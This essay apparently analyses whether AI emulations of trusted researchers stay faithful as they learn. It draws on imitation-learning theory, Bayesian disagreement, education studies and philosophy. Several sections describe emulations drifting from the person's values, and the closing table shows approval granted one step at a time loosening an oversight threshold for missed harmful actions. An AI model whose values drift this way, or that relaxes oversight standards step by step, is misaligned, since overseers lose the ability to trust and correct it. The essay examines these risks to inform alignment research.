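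If people are anything like this, small errors would matter less in an emulation of an established researcher than in one of a first-year student, but that is only an analogy. The distance between the networks' weights also didn't grow exponentially, so no constant L above 1 fits the data. The networks that diverged had learned the same task in different ways, but they performed about equally well because they trained long enough to reach similar scores.

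Builders can't rely on an L below 1 to keep an imitator's errors small. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied imitators that learn from recordings of an expert, with no further feedback, in problems like steering a robot, where actions vary smoothly. They considered systems in which disturbances die away by themselves, and experts who act smoothly and predictably. For some of these systems, they proved that any equally smooth and predictable imitator will make errors in use that are larger than its errors on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

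The recordings show what the expert does on her own path, and they can fit two systems that need different corrections off that path. The imitator can't tell which system it is in. Whichever corrections it learns will make small errors bigger in one of the two systems.

In the gap model, this amounts to an update error that gets worse as the emulation moves away from the person. Suppose L is 0.9 and the error at each step is 0.01 plus a fifth of the current gap. Then

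d(t+1) = 0.9·d(t) + 0.2·d(t) + 0.01 = 1.1·d(t) + 0.01

and a perfect starting copy reaches a gap of 11.6 after 50 steps, far beyond the point where the scale means anything. The person's own learning shrinks differences, but the emulation's imitation of it magnifies them.

Simchowitz and colleagues also describe conditions that avoid the problem. If the imitator chooses among discrete options, such as words, earlier results show that errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. Imitation also works when the recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations, and in their simulations some more complicated imitators, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, avoided the problem. A language model that writes text chooses among discrete options, so the polynomial limit applies to it. But a researcher's record covers only one life, so it gives little evidence of how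 she would have changed on paths she didn't take.

### Evidence that brings opinions together

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesian learners who see the same results will usually end up agreeing, even if their opinions differed greatly at the start. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* includes the theorem and its proof.

Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of results, and P and Q are the probabilities they assign to everything the stream might do. If every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q, then with probability 1 according to Q, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero as the results come in. If the condition also holds the other way round, both people assign probability 1 to this convergence. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute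 Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-way condition as meaning that the two people "agree on what events are possible".

The proof uses the ratio of the probability Q gave to the results so far to the probability P gave them. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio settles at a positive number. If one person thought another result much more likely than the other person did, that result would move the ratio again. So once the ratio has settled, the two people must be making nearly the same predictions.

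People who start with very different beliefs can converge quickly. One person thinks a hypothesis is 90% likely and another thinks it is 10% likely. They see ten independent results, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each result doubles the odds in favor of the hypothesis, so all ten multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The first person's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, and the second person's rise from 1:9 to about 114:1.

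| Results seen | First person | Second person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.182 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.986 | 0.471 | 0.516 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

An emulation with badly wrong initial opinions would be in the second person's position. Ten clear results would nearly correct it, but its initial opinions would still affect its odds. The first person's odds are 81 times the second person's both at the start and at the end. On a scale of odds, L is exactly 1. The two people agree because the evidence is strong enough to bring their odds to 9,216 to 1 and 114 to 1, which lead to the same conclusion for most purposes.

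Early evidence can widen the gap between two people's beliefs before later evidence closes it. Suppose two people both think a new idea is unlikely, one giving it 1% and the other 0.1%. After the same ten results, the first gives it 91% and the second 51%, so the gap grows from less than one percentage point to 41. After twenty results, both give it more than 99.9%. A researcher who had to decide after ten results whether to spend the next year on the idea might well decide differently from her emulation.

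The theorem also doesn't guarantee quick agreement. QuantEcon simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, one initially expecting about 11% heads and the other about 89%. After 600 flips, their predictions for the next flip were only about one percentage point apart. But the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event was still 0.23, down from 0.99. By QuantEcon's approximation, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

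All of this requires both people to read each result in the same way, which in the gap model means that they have the same update rule and ε is zero. It also applies only to what they expect to happen, since seeing the same results gives two people no reason to want the same things. According to *Merging and testing opinions* (2014), the condition about what is possible is both sufficient and essentially necessary for merging. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that learning theories need substantive restrictions on people's beliefs beyond rationality.

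### Ideas missing from the list

A Bayesian who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. If she gives it one chance in a million, twenty results that each favor it 2 to 1 are enough to make it about as likely as not. Here, a very small error in the starting person would change what she ends up believing.

Two people can also disagree forever without either seeing anything she thought impossible. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads exactly half the time, and the other is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Any finite run of heads and tails is possible on both views, so no flip will ever prove either of them wrong. Because both are certain, no amount of flipping will change their minds about the long-run frequency.

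Two people who agree on what is possible can still fail to merge if the truth is missing from both lists. Suppose they think a coin must land heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and one gives 60% a 0.9 chance while the other gives it 0.1. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies their odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever the number of heads equals the number of tails, which keeps happening with a fair coin, they are back at 0.9 and 0.1. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which guarantees merging with probability 1 according to the two people's own beliefs, because those beliefs ruled out a fair coin.

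Researchers rarely give an idea exactly zero probability, but often they haven't thought of it yet, which has the same effect until they do. In 1986 Wiles had no opinion on whether Flach's construction would extend to his problem, because the construction didn't exist yet. When a person thinks of a new hypothesis, she has to give it some probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what that should be. An emulation could match all her opinions about the ideas she already has and still think of different new ones, or give the same new ones different probabilities.

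### One result, two readings

In the example of ten results, both people thought each result favoured the hypothesis by 2 to 1. Now suppose that the person who started at 0.1 reads every result the other way, as 1 to 2. Her odds fall from 1 in 9 to 1 in 9,216, so she ends at 0.0001 while the other person ends at 0.9999. Even if both begin at 0.5, they finish at 0.999 and 0.001.

People can have good reasons for interpreting the same result differently. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives an example in which Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so she concludes that Smith is the better player and he concludes that Jones is. One conversation would clear this up. In research, the dispute is often over something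 like whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that people can fail to learn how to read results, however many they see, even when they are almost certain what the results mean. In their simplest example, the truth is either A or B, and every result is an a or a b. Two people each think that if A is true, the long-run share of a's will be very close to some value above one half, and that if B is true, the same holds for b's. Each also allows a small chance that the results carry no information.

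Suppose the first person expects 70% a's if A is true and the second expects 72%, both with very little leeway. If the share of a's turns out to be 70%, the first person concludes that A is true. The second person expected 72% or 28%, so she concludes that the results are probably uninformative and returns to her initial opinion. If the first person initially gave A a probability of 1/3 and the second gave it 2/3, then in the model they end up at least 1/3 apart whatever share of a's they see, as their initial doubts and leeway shrink towards nothing. Each is nearly certain in advance that she will find the truth and that the other will not.

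People often react to surprising data as the second person does, though the reaction may sound unreasonable. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors who suspect a country of running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would suggest faulty instruments.

Their general result is that any standard model in which people come to agree can be turned into one in which they don't by adding some arbitrarily small uncertainty about what results mean. Agreement survives if extreme possibilities become unlikely quickly enough, as with a normal distribution, and breaks down if they do so slowly, as with a Pareto distribution. Even then, the two people come to agree about how often each kind of result will turn up, but they disagree about the underlying question, which is usually what matters.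 Two researchers could predict the next experiment equally well and still disagree about whether their method works.

The disagreement may also take a long time to show. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when the uncertainty is small, even if the two people's beliefs start and end far apart, they will be close together for long periods in between. An emulation could agree with the person about everything through a fairly long trial and disagree with her later, when finer details of the evidence begin to matter.

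In the Bayesian picture, how a person would interpret results is as much a part of the starting person as her opinion of the hypothesis, and it's harder to copy. A researcher could use a questionnaire to ask whether she thinks a method will work, but would have to ask many more questions to learn how she would interpret each possible result.

### Moving apart on the same evidence

People's beliefs can also diverge even when they agree completely on how to interpret each result. Jern and colleagues give the example of two doctors whose patient has one of four diseases. A1 and A2 belong to one class, B1 and B2 to another, and the treatment depends only on the class. A test gives the right disease 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. Both doctors know this, and they differ only in how common they think each disease is. They order two tests, and one comes back A1 and the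 other B1.

A patient with A1 or B1 would produce this pair of results with probability 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07, and a patient with A2 or B2 with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The first doctor thinks A1 is rare and B1 common, so she suspects that the A1 result is a mistake and becomes more confident in class B. The second doctor thinks the opposite and becomes more confident in class A. The third doctor in this table isn't in the original example, but she shows what it means for an emulation:

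| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Class A before the tests | Class A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 5% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 35% | 18% |
| Second doctor | 40% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 65% | 82% |
| Third doctor | 30% | 5% | 25% | 40% | 35% | 50% |

The third doctor starts with the same opinion about the class as the first, at 35%. If she were an emulation of the first doctor, builders who checked only that opinion would have called her a perfect copy. After two tests, she is at 50% and the first doctor is at 18%.

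Jern and colleagues proved that this can't happen when a result depends only on the question at issue, because everyone who reads the result the same way must then move in the same direction. It requires another factor that affects the result, such as which disease within the class the patient has. In their simulations, which used randomly chosen probabilities in three structures of this kind, the two learners' beliefs moved apart in only 5% to 12% of cases, but a research project involves many such updates. The simulated learners were ideal reasoners, but in a recent experiment by Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, people given a task of this kind polarized less than ideal reasoners would.

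More tests would eventually bring the doctors to agree, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies. If seven of ten tests indicate B1 and one indicates each of the other three diseases, even the second doctor, who thought B1 was the rarest, gives it a probability above 99.9%. So this kind of polarization is temporary, as long as the evidence keeps coming. But if the doctors have to start treatment after two tests, they will treat the patient differently.

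### Choosing what to look at

So far, both learners have seen the same results, but researchers choose most of the results they see. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a similar problem in game theory, where players never learn what would have happened after moves that nobody makes, so they can keep mistaken beliefs about those moves indefinitely.

Suppose a researcher has a familiar method that works on half the problems she tries it on, and hears of a new method that, unknown to her, works on 70%. Each month she uses whichever she thinks is better. If she first guesses that the new method works 55% of the time, she will try it and probably learn the true figure. If she guesses 45%, she will never try it and will go on believing 45%. A gap of 10 percentage points between two such people grows to 25 and stays there. If they had guessed 50.1% and 49.9%, a gap of 0.2 points would have grown to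 about 20, so L is very large near a threshold like this one.

Luck can also lead two identical people to different endpoints. Suppose that her guess of 55% carries as much weight as having seen 11 successes in 20 attempts, and that she keeps using the new method unless her estimate falls below half. If her first three attempts fail, her estimate drops to 11 in 23, or 48%, and she gives up on the method for good. If the method works 70% of the time, the first three attempts will all fail about 3% of the time. So a perfect emulation with her exact update rule could give up on a method that she would have kept, only because its first few problems were hard. The builders would have no error to fix, since the original researcher might also end up somewhere different if she could start again.

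Real researchers aren't this rigid. They try things they expect to fail, out of curiosity or because a student wants to, and they hear about methods other people use. But choosing one approach still means learning less about the others. When Wiles took up Flach's construction in 1991, he stopped collecting evidence about his earlier approach. He returned to it only because his extension of Flach's method failed and Taylor's hope of repairing the extension led him to take one last look at what was wrong with it. An emulation of Wiles might never have found out that the earlier approach could be finished if its extension of Flach's method had worked, or if Taylor had been less persistent.

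Emulations that work as a chain of short-lived copies lose agreement for a different reason, since most of the evidence never reaches the later copies. A single long-lived emulation can avoid this problem but still have all the problems above.

### Theorems and research programmes

Some research questions are close to the case where differences shrink, so the starting person makes little difference to the final answer. Once someone has written down a full proof of a theorem, competent mathematicians who check it will nearly all reach the same verdict, whatever they thought beforehand. In 1986 many considered the modularity conjecture out of reach, but after 1995 almost no one doubted that Wiles and Taylor had proved it for semistable curves. A rough emulation of Wiles that found a valid proof would have proved the same theorem, and other people could have checked the proof without trusting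 the emulation.

The starting person matters more to whether anyone reaches the answer than to what the answer is. A mathematician with less patience than Wiles might have given up in 1988, and one who had never studied Iwasawa theory would have needed a different route, if there was one. So even with a theorem, only the final verdict doesn't depend on the starting person. Reaching it takes years of choices about what to try next, and those choices are like the researcher's choice between two methods.

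When the starting person has to choose a research programme, her initial tastes could decide much of what she ends up believing. So could small mistakes in copying those tastes, or a lucky result in the first year. Suppose a group has to decide whether interpretability or oversight deserves most of its effort over the next five years. The best programme may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Few results bear directly on the question, and they arrive slowly. When an experiment in one approach fails, people who prefer the other may conclude that the approach is hopeless, while its supporters conclude that the experiment was badly run. Each side also gets most of its results from the programme it already chose.

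Many questions in alignment research fall somewhere in between. Researchers can settle whether an oversight method catches the errors they planted in a test by running it enough times. But two careful people could see all the same results and still disagree about whether the planted errors are like the ones that matter. Builders could get some idea of which kind of question they were facing by running several emulations with slightly different starting points and seeing how far apart they finished. That would measure L for the emulations, which may differ from L for the person.

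## What studies of human learners show about start and end

Education researchers have followed thousands of students who began with different amounts of knowledge and practised the same skills. These studies give some idea of whether early differences shrink, persist or grow. Psychologists have shown people the same examples in different orders to see whether they reach the same conclusion, and economists have tracked what happens to scientists who change subject.

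### Where students start and how fast they improve

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023), Koedinger, Carvalho, Liu and McLaughlin analysed 27 sets of records from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. Nearly 7,000 learners, from elementary school to college, had made 1.3 million attempts at problems in mathematics, science, language and computer science. For each student and each skill, the researchers fitted a straight line:

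log odds of a correct answer = start + rate × number of earlier attempts

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A 50% chance is 0 on this scale, and an 80% chance is about 1.4. Both the start and the rate can vary across students and skills.

A typical student had about a 65% chance of being right on the first attempt at a skill and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. Students differed more in where they started than in how fast they learned. A student at the 25th percentile for initial knowledge needed about 13 attempts to reach 80%, while one at the 75th needed about 4. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed 8 attempts, and one at the 75th needed 7. Koedinger told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that students start and end in different places but are "making progress at the same rates".

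In the gap model, this is the case where L is close to 1. The middle half of students typically spanned 0.83 log odds in initial knowledge but only 0.018 log odds per attempt in learning rate. Students would need about 46 attempts at one skill for the difference in learning rate to add up to the difference in initial knowledge, and most made far fewer.

Other studies have found similar patterns. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, reported robust support for that regularity among more than 15,000 students using the maths tutoring program MATHia. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells MATHia. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that general chemistry students started with widely varying knowledge but had nearly parallel learning curves. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*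 reports four experiments in which people learned sequences of movements without deliberate effort. No one was consistently better at this than the others, although the same people differed reliably in working memory and processing speed.

If researchers were like these students, emulating one would be easier, because builders could use a typical human learning rate and concentrate on copying what that researcher knows.

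### Which attempts to count

There are two serious objections to the finding that students learn at similar rates. First, Justin Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that the method starts measuring when practice begins, so it ignores whatever students learn from the instruction before that. Suppose two students know nothing about a topic before a lesson, and afterwards one starts practising at 80% and the other at 40%. If both then improve at the same rate, the model treats them as equally fast learners with different initial knowledge, although one learned far more from the lesson.

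The other objection is about which attempts to include in the calculation. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, fitted the same model to 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the original numbers. Then they kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in initial knowledge changed by a median of −1.5%, while the estimated spread in learning rate rose by a median of 118%.

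In nine datasets they could fit short sequences of attempts (ten or fewer) separately from longer ones, and learning rates varied more in the short sequences in all nine. The difference can be large. Among 51 high school students learning geometry, a student who started one standard deviation behind but learned one standard deviation faster than average would catch up to the average student after about six attempts, based on estimates from short sequences. Based on estimates from long sequences, it would take about 54.

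A likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off. Suppose one student gains one unit of log odds in five attempts and another takes ten, then both stop improving. The first student learns twice as fast over the first five attempts, but over a hundred attempts their average rates are equal because each has gained one unit. Long sequences also heavily influence the original analysis. In one dataset, the 16% of sequences longer than ten attempts contained 80% of all attempts.

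The new estimates don't prove that students learn at very different rates, since a small spread can still be small after doubling. Short sequences contain less information about each student, and Lee and colleagues don't settle on one of several possible explanations. In many tutoring programs, for example, students move on as soon as they master a skill, so the fast learners leave the shortest sequences. The large differences in starting knowledge appear in every version of the analysis, but the claim that learning rates are nearly equal is much less secure.

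Even if that finding were secure, the starting differences would still need an explanation. Some come from better schools or more practice, but small differences in how fast people learn can also add up to large differences in knowledge over many years. What a researcher knows when she is copied therefore partly reflects how she learns. A builder who copies her knowledge but gives the copy an average way of learning may be discarding what produced that knowledge.

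### Ending ahead without learning more

Prior knowledge predicts how much people know after learning, but not how much they learn. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) combined 493 studies covering 126,050 participants from 47 countries. What people knew before learning had a correlation of 0.53 with what they knew afterwards, which is strong by the usual standards of psychology. But prior knowledge had a correlation of −0.06 with normalised gain, the fraction of the missing points that a person gained, and this was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

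The following invented example shows how both can be true. Four people take a test with a maximum of 200 points, study, and take it again:

| | Before | After | Share of missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 110 | one half |
| Bea | 40 | 80 | one quarter |
| Cal | 60 | 95 | one quarter |
| Dan | 80 | 140 | one half |

The correlation between the scores before and after is 0.53, the same as in the meta-analysis. Dan scores highest on both tests, and Bea scores below Cal on both. But the correlation between the first score and the share gained is exactly zero, because the two best learners were the people who knew the least and the most at the start. Someone who saw only the first test could make a reasonable guess about the final ranking but could not tell who would learn well.

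Intelligence doesn't explain most of the link between prior and later knowledge. In the 45 studies where Simonsmeier and colleagues could control for it, the correlation fell only from 0.52 to 0.48. In nine experiments where researchers randomly chose who received extra knowledge beforehand, the correlation was 0.39, which suggests that the knowledge itself helps.

The average gain correlation is about zero, but a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.69 and 0.62. At the high end, people who know more also learn more, so the gap between them and others widens, which education researchers call the Matthew effect. At the low end, people who know less catch up. Simonsmeier and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge helps and hinders at the same time, because it lets people interpret new information and remember it in larger chunks but also draws their attention to whatever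 worked before, so they can miss a better solution. Wiles's early hopes for Iwasawa theory could be an example of both.

Studies of human learners also suggest that prior knowledge may matter only up to a threshold. Children need to understand whole numbers before they can learn fractions, but a child who is slightly quicker at adding whole numbers may not learn fractions any better. If so, a rough emulation of a mathematician might do as well as a good one if both know enough to start, and an emulation that lacks one essential concept might make no progress.

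Research is probably closer to the cases where the gap widens, because researchers do demanding work and read a lot. Prior knowledge tended to go with larger gains when instruction was demanding and smaller gains when it was easy. It also correlated positively with gains when people learned from written material (0.22) and negatively when they didn't (−0.19). But these comparisons were exploratory, the participants were 11 years old on average, and Simonsmeier and colleagues know of no theory that predicts the effect of written material. Test scores also don't record which ideas a person holds. An emulation could match a researcher's score on every test of her field and still learn quite differently from her, so builders would have to compare how the two change.

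### The same six examples in two orders

An experiment by Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, recorded the ideas themselves. Participants watched animations in which a "magic egg" with stripes and spots bumped into a stick made of segments, and the stick changed length. They had to work out the rule, which was

new length = stripes × old length − spots

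An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

Participants saw three examples, wrote down their best guess at the rule, and predicted the results for eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. Then they saw three more examples and did the same, with the first three still on the screen. One group started with examples that involved only the stripes, which made the multiplication fairly easy to spot. Another group saw the same two sets in the opposite order. For some participants, the researchers swapped the roles of stripes and spots.

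By the end, both groups could see all six examples. In the group that started with the easy examples, 38% described the correct rule, compared with 6% in the other group. The first group's predictions matched the rule 45% of the time and the second group's 23%, while random guessing would match it about 6% of the time. Of the people in the first group who noticed early that one feature multiplied the length, 79% went on to find the whole rule. In the second group, 89% began with a complicated guess, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with fewer. After seeing the easy examples, half of those people kept their guess or made it more complicated.

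An ideal Bayesian wouldn't behave like this, because multiplying the same likelihoods gives the same answer in any order. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a model of a learner who can consider only a few ideas at a time. When an idea works, the learner stores it and can use it as a single building block for the next one. Someone who has stored "stripes multiply the length" needs only one more step to reach the full rule, instead of having to find it all at once. This model reproduced the order effect, but a standard Bayesian model that built every rule from the same fixed parts did not.

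Stored ideas are only part of the explanation. In two further experiments, participants saw examples that fitted either the original rule or

new length = stripes × (old length − spots)

People who learned about multiplication first strongly favoured the original rule. If people simply reused whatever they had learned first, those who learned about subtraction first should have favoured the second rule. Only five did, while 9% found the original rule, compared with 25% of the multiplication-first group. Participants seem to have preferred adding and subtracting at the end, whatever order the examples came in.

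Two learners can have the same initial beliefs and way of learning, see the same six examples, and still end up with different concepts. Copying the starting person and giving her the right evidence may therefore not be enough for an emulation. It would also need the researcher's half-finished ideas, her limits on how many possibilities she can consider, and roughly the order in which she saw the evidence.

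The researchers assigned the order at random, so it almost certainly caused the difference. But the task took about ten minutes, the participants were ordinary adults recruited online, and nobody told them whether their guesses were right. Over eight years, a person has many chances to abandon a bad idea or to build on it.

### What happens to scientists who change subject

In *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, Bramley, Zhao and colleagues argue that people always form new ideas by making small changes to their current picture of the world and recombining its parts. If so, a scientist should make progress most easily close to what she already knows.

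Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found something like this in millions of scientific papers and patents, as they report in *The pivot penalty in research*. They measured how far each new paper moved from its author's recent work by comparing the journals that the papers cited. Someone who cites the same journals in the same proportions has not moved at all, and someone who cites none of the same journals has moved as far as possible. Of papers published in 2020, about 7% of those closest to their author's earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. This penalty appears in nearly every field and has grown over the past fifty years.

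Hill and colleagues tested whether changing subject itself harms scientists' work, or whether scientists change subject because their work is already going badly. They looked at events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers who moved further from their earlier work to study COVID-19 still faced a larger penalty.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, praised the working paper's data and framework. But the reviewer thought the paper had not explored the benefits of changing subject enough, and offered other explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure pivots. By that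 measure, Wiles would probably have counted as hardly moving between 1986 and 1994, even though he changed his methods completely, because number theorists cite much the same journals whatever methods they use.

Whether a faithful emulation should show the same penalty depends on what causes the penalty. Some of it probably comes from lacking the knowledge and judgement of specialists in the new field. An accurate copy would lack them too, although one that ran a hundred times faster could spend the equivalent of years acquiring them before it wrote anything. Another part may come from readers, who are less likely to notice or cite a newcomer. A faithful emulation doesn't need to reproduce that part, because it isn't a fact about the person.

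If a language model imitating an expert on oversight does equally good work on oversight, interpretability and cryptography, it most likely already knew about all three, like the simulated pupils who got nearly every question right. Builders could check by asking both the emulation and the expert to write proposals on topics at different distances from her work, and having specialists rate them without knowing who wrote which. If her ratings fall with distance and the emulation's do not, the emulation is not showing what she would have done, though it may be more useful than she is.

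The penalty also affects whom to copy. If the problem is far from a trusted researcher's past work, her record is weaker evidence of how well she would do on it, and a less famous person whose work is closer to it could be a better choice. But some of the most valuable ideas may come from people who moved far from their earlier work and succeeded, and an average over millions of papers gives little information about them.

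### From pupils to one researcher

These findings describe groups, but an emulation has to match one person. With a correlation of 0.53, knowing someone's first score narrows the spread of her likely final scores by only about 15%. The remaining uncertainty may matter even more among researchers, because people with doctorates in the same subject differ less in basic knowledge than schoolchildren do.

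The classroom results also come from problems with known answers, where software can mark every attempt. A student who starts behind will usually reach the same correct method if she keeps practising. This kind of learning is more like checking a finished proof than choosing a research programme, which no one can mark for years. The magic egg experiment, though much simpler, is closer to choosing a programme because the participants had to invent a rule and got no feedback.

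The four studies measured correct answers, concepts and citations, but not what people came to care about. A student's progress in fractions is poor evidence about whether a researcher, after five years on a problem, would value a different kind of result or trust different colleagues. Builders can infer from this research that prior knowledge has lasting effects and that the order of experiences can change what people conclude. They would need separate evidence about how the researcher's judgement and aims change.

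## Whether trust in the starting person carries over to the changed one

People who want to rely on an emulated researcher usually reason like this:

1. We trust the starting person.
2. The emulation is faithful to her.
3. So we can trust what the emulation concludes and what it becomes.

If a person is trustworthy, trusting a faithful snapshot of her is fairly sound, at least on questions she could already answer. Trusting a learner emulation also requires assuming that she would still be trustworthy after the learning. Fidelity doesn't guarantee this. If the builders copy both her state and her update rule exactly, the emulation will change in a way she could have changed, which is reassuring only if she would have stayed trustworthy through those changes.

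Even the plainest statement of the argument relies on the premise that trust in the starting person carries over to the changed one. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky was willing to hand Christiano enormous power because he expected to get it back. But a later Christiano, who had held the power for some time, would have to return it.

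In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said that the kind of error in a copy matters as much as its size. If a copy were exactly Christiano but five IQ points dumber, and this were known to be the only difference, Yudkowsky would trust it almost as much as Christiano himself. If people knew only that they couldn't tell the copy from a human, he would expect no protection against flaws people can't detect. The same applies to update rules. An emulation that changes as Christiano would, only more slowly, is the first kind of copy. One that passes for him in a day of conversation is closer to the second, because a day gives little evidence about how it will change over five years.

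### Ordinary lives and very long ones

The best defence of the missing premise is that people already accept it for one another. If the researcher had spent five years on the problem herself, few people would have asked her to prove afterwards that she was still the person they had trusted. Some governments appoint judges for life, knowing that their views will change. Refusing to change can also make someone less trustworthy, as it would a researcher who held the same opinions after five years of contrary results. An exact copy changes as she would have, so distrusting it for changing seems to hold it to a stricter standard than the original.

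People trust judges partly because they have seen many judges grow old and know roughly how much a career changes someone. Judges also have colleagues and critics throughout their careers. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would live through fifty years in six months. If a human colleague took a day to answer its question, it would wait more than three months of its own time. It would have to slow down for human company or spend most of its life among other emulations, perhaps copies of itself, and nobody has seen how that changes a person.

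In his exchange with Byrnes, Cole Wyeth made the related point that nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of someone over that time would do. Part of the difficulty is that there is no record to check the emulation's update rule against. Another part is that it isn't clear what "faithful" means here. The researcher would have aged and died long before year 600, so to keep the emulation going, the builders have to leave out her ageing and perhaps enlarge her memory, and nothing about the real person settles how they should do it.

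In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, though he grants that someone could break this by running it 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane. He thinks near-perfect agreement is possible for some people. But he expects that an emulation would drift from its original unless somebody prevented it, and that it would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals. The two can drift apart even if the copy is perfect, because they have different experiences from the first day and both change, so after five years neither is the person everyone agreed to trust.

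### Changes that the earlier self can't assess

Asking the starting person is one way to test whether the change was acceptable, but two philosophers have given reasons to doubt that she could answer.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned without them and also change what she cares about. Having a first child is one of the main examples. Someone without children can't imagine what it will be like to be a parent to her own child, and once she knows, she may judge her life by different preferences. Paul says in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that this leaves people without an "internal guide", because they can't look within themselves to forecast how they will respond.

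Suppose the builders ask a researcher, before the run, whether she approves of the person she will become after five years on the problem. Because the problem is new, she can't ask people who have worked on similar ones what it was like. Much research isn't transformative in Paul's sense, since learning a theorem usually doesn't change a person's aims. But discovering after five years that the approach she had devoted her career to can't work might well be transformative.

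Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet have, such as a student who takes a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music she can't hear yet. In the chapter *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard argues that nobody creates a new value in herself by endorsing it, because she can only endorse what she already values. She could check whether her existing values fit together and conclude that she ought to care about something new, but that conclusion wouldn't by itself make her care about it.

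She could then set out to change herself accordingly. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show why this doesn't solve the problem. If the new value follows from her old ones, her old self already contained it and she has created nothing. If it doesn't follow from them, she didn't bring it about herself. Callard answers that the later self sets the standard. The aspirant has a dim idea of the person she is trying to become, and corrects herself by it as it gets clearer. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic", meaning that part of each reason appeals to the person she is now, while only the person she will become can fully see the rest.

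According to a review of *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Paul and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit still assume that a person makes a single decision to be changed and that the transformation then unfolds by itself. Callard thinks the person works on the change throughout. In an endorsement reproduced by The Portobello Bookshop, Paul praised the book and described this form of rationality as "not a matter of decision-making at all".

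If Paul is right, the starting person could approve an emulation run in advance, but her approval would be close to a guess. If Callard is right, her approval covers only what she already valued, so requiring it would rule out the cases where she came to value something new. The later self's approval is no better as a test for outsiders, because someone drawn into a cult also looks up to the person she is becoming and is glad afterwards that she changed.

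Callard was explaining how people can be a source of their own values, not offering outsiders a test. But her account suggests something the builders could look for in a log of the emulation's work. She says that teachers and friends can help a person acquire a value, but usually only if the person takes part. If the emulation raised objections, tried things and kept returning to the question, its new aims look more like its own than if they appeared overnight after it read one document. Checking for this effort would help to catch faults and crude manipulation, but it wouldn't catch the cult, because recruits often work hard at their conversion.

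### Approval at every step

If five years is too far ahead for the starting person to judge, the builders could ask about a shorter period. Each version of the person would only have to approve the next one, which is close enough for them to understand. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. A reader replied that people could hope to get there by "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Carlsmith thought this was a reasonable process to defer to.

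This example shows how such a process can go wrong. A researcher has to decide when an oversight method is good enough to use on a powerful AI system. At the start, she would accept at most one missed harmful action in 10,000. She is open-minded, so she would approve of any later self whose limit was within a factor of two of her own, and attribute the difference to experience. Every simulated year, she finds a decent reason to relax the limit, and she doubles it. One year the missed actions turn out to have been minor, and the next year the limit is holding up useful work.

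| Simulated year | Missed harmful actions she accepts per 10,000 | Would last year's self approve? | Would the starting person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | yes | no |
| 5 | 32 | yes | no |
| 10 | 1,024 | yes | no |

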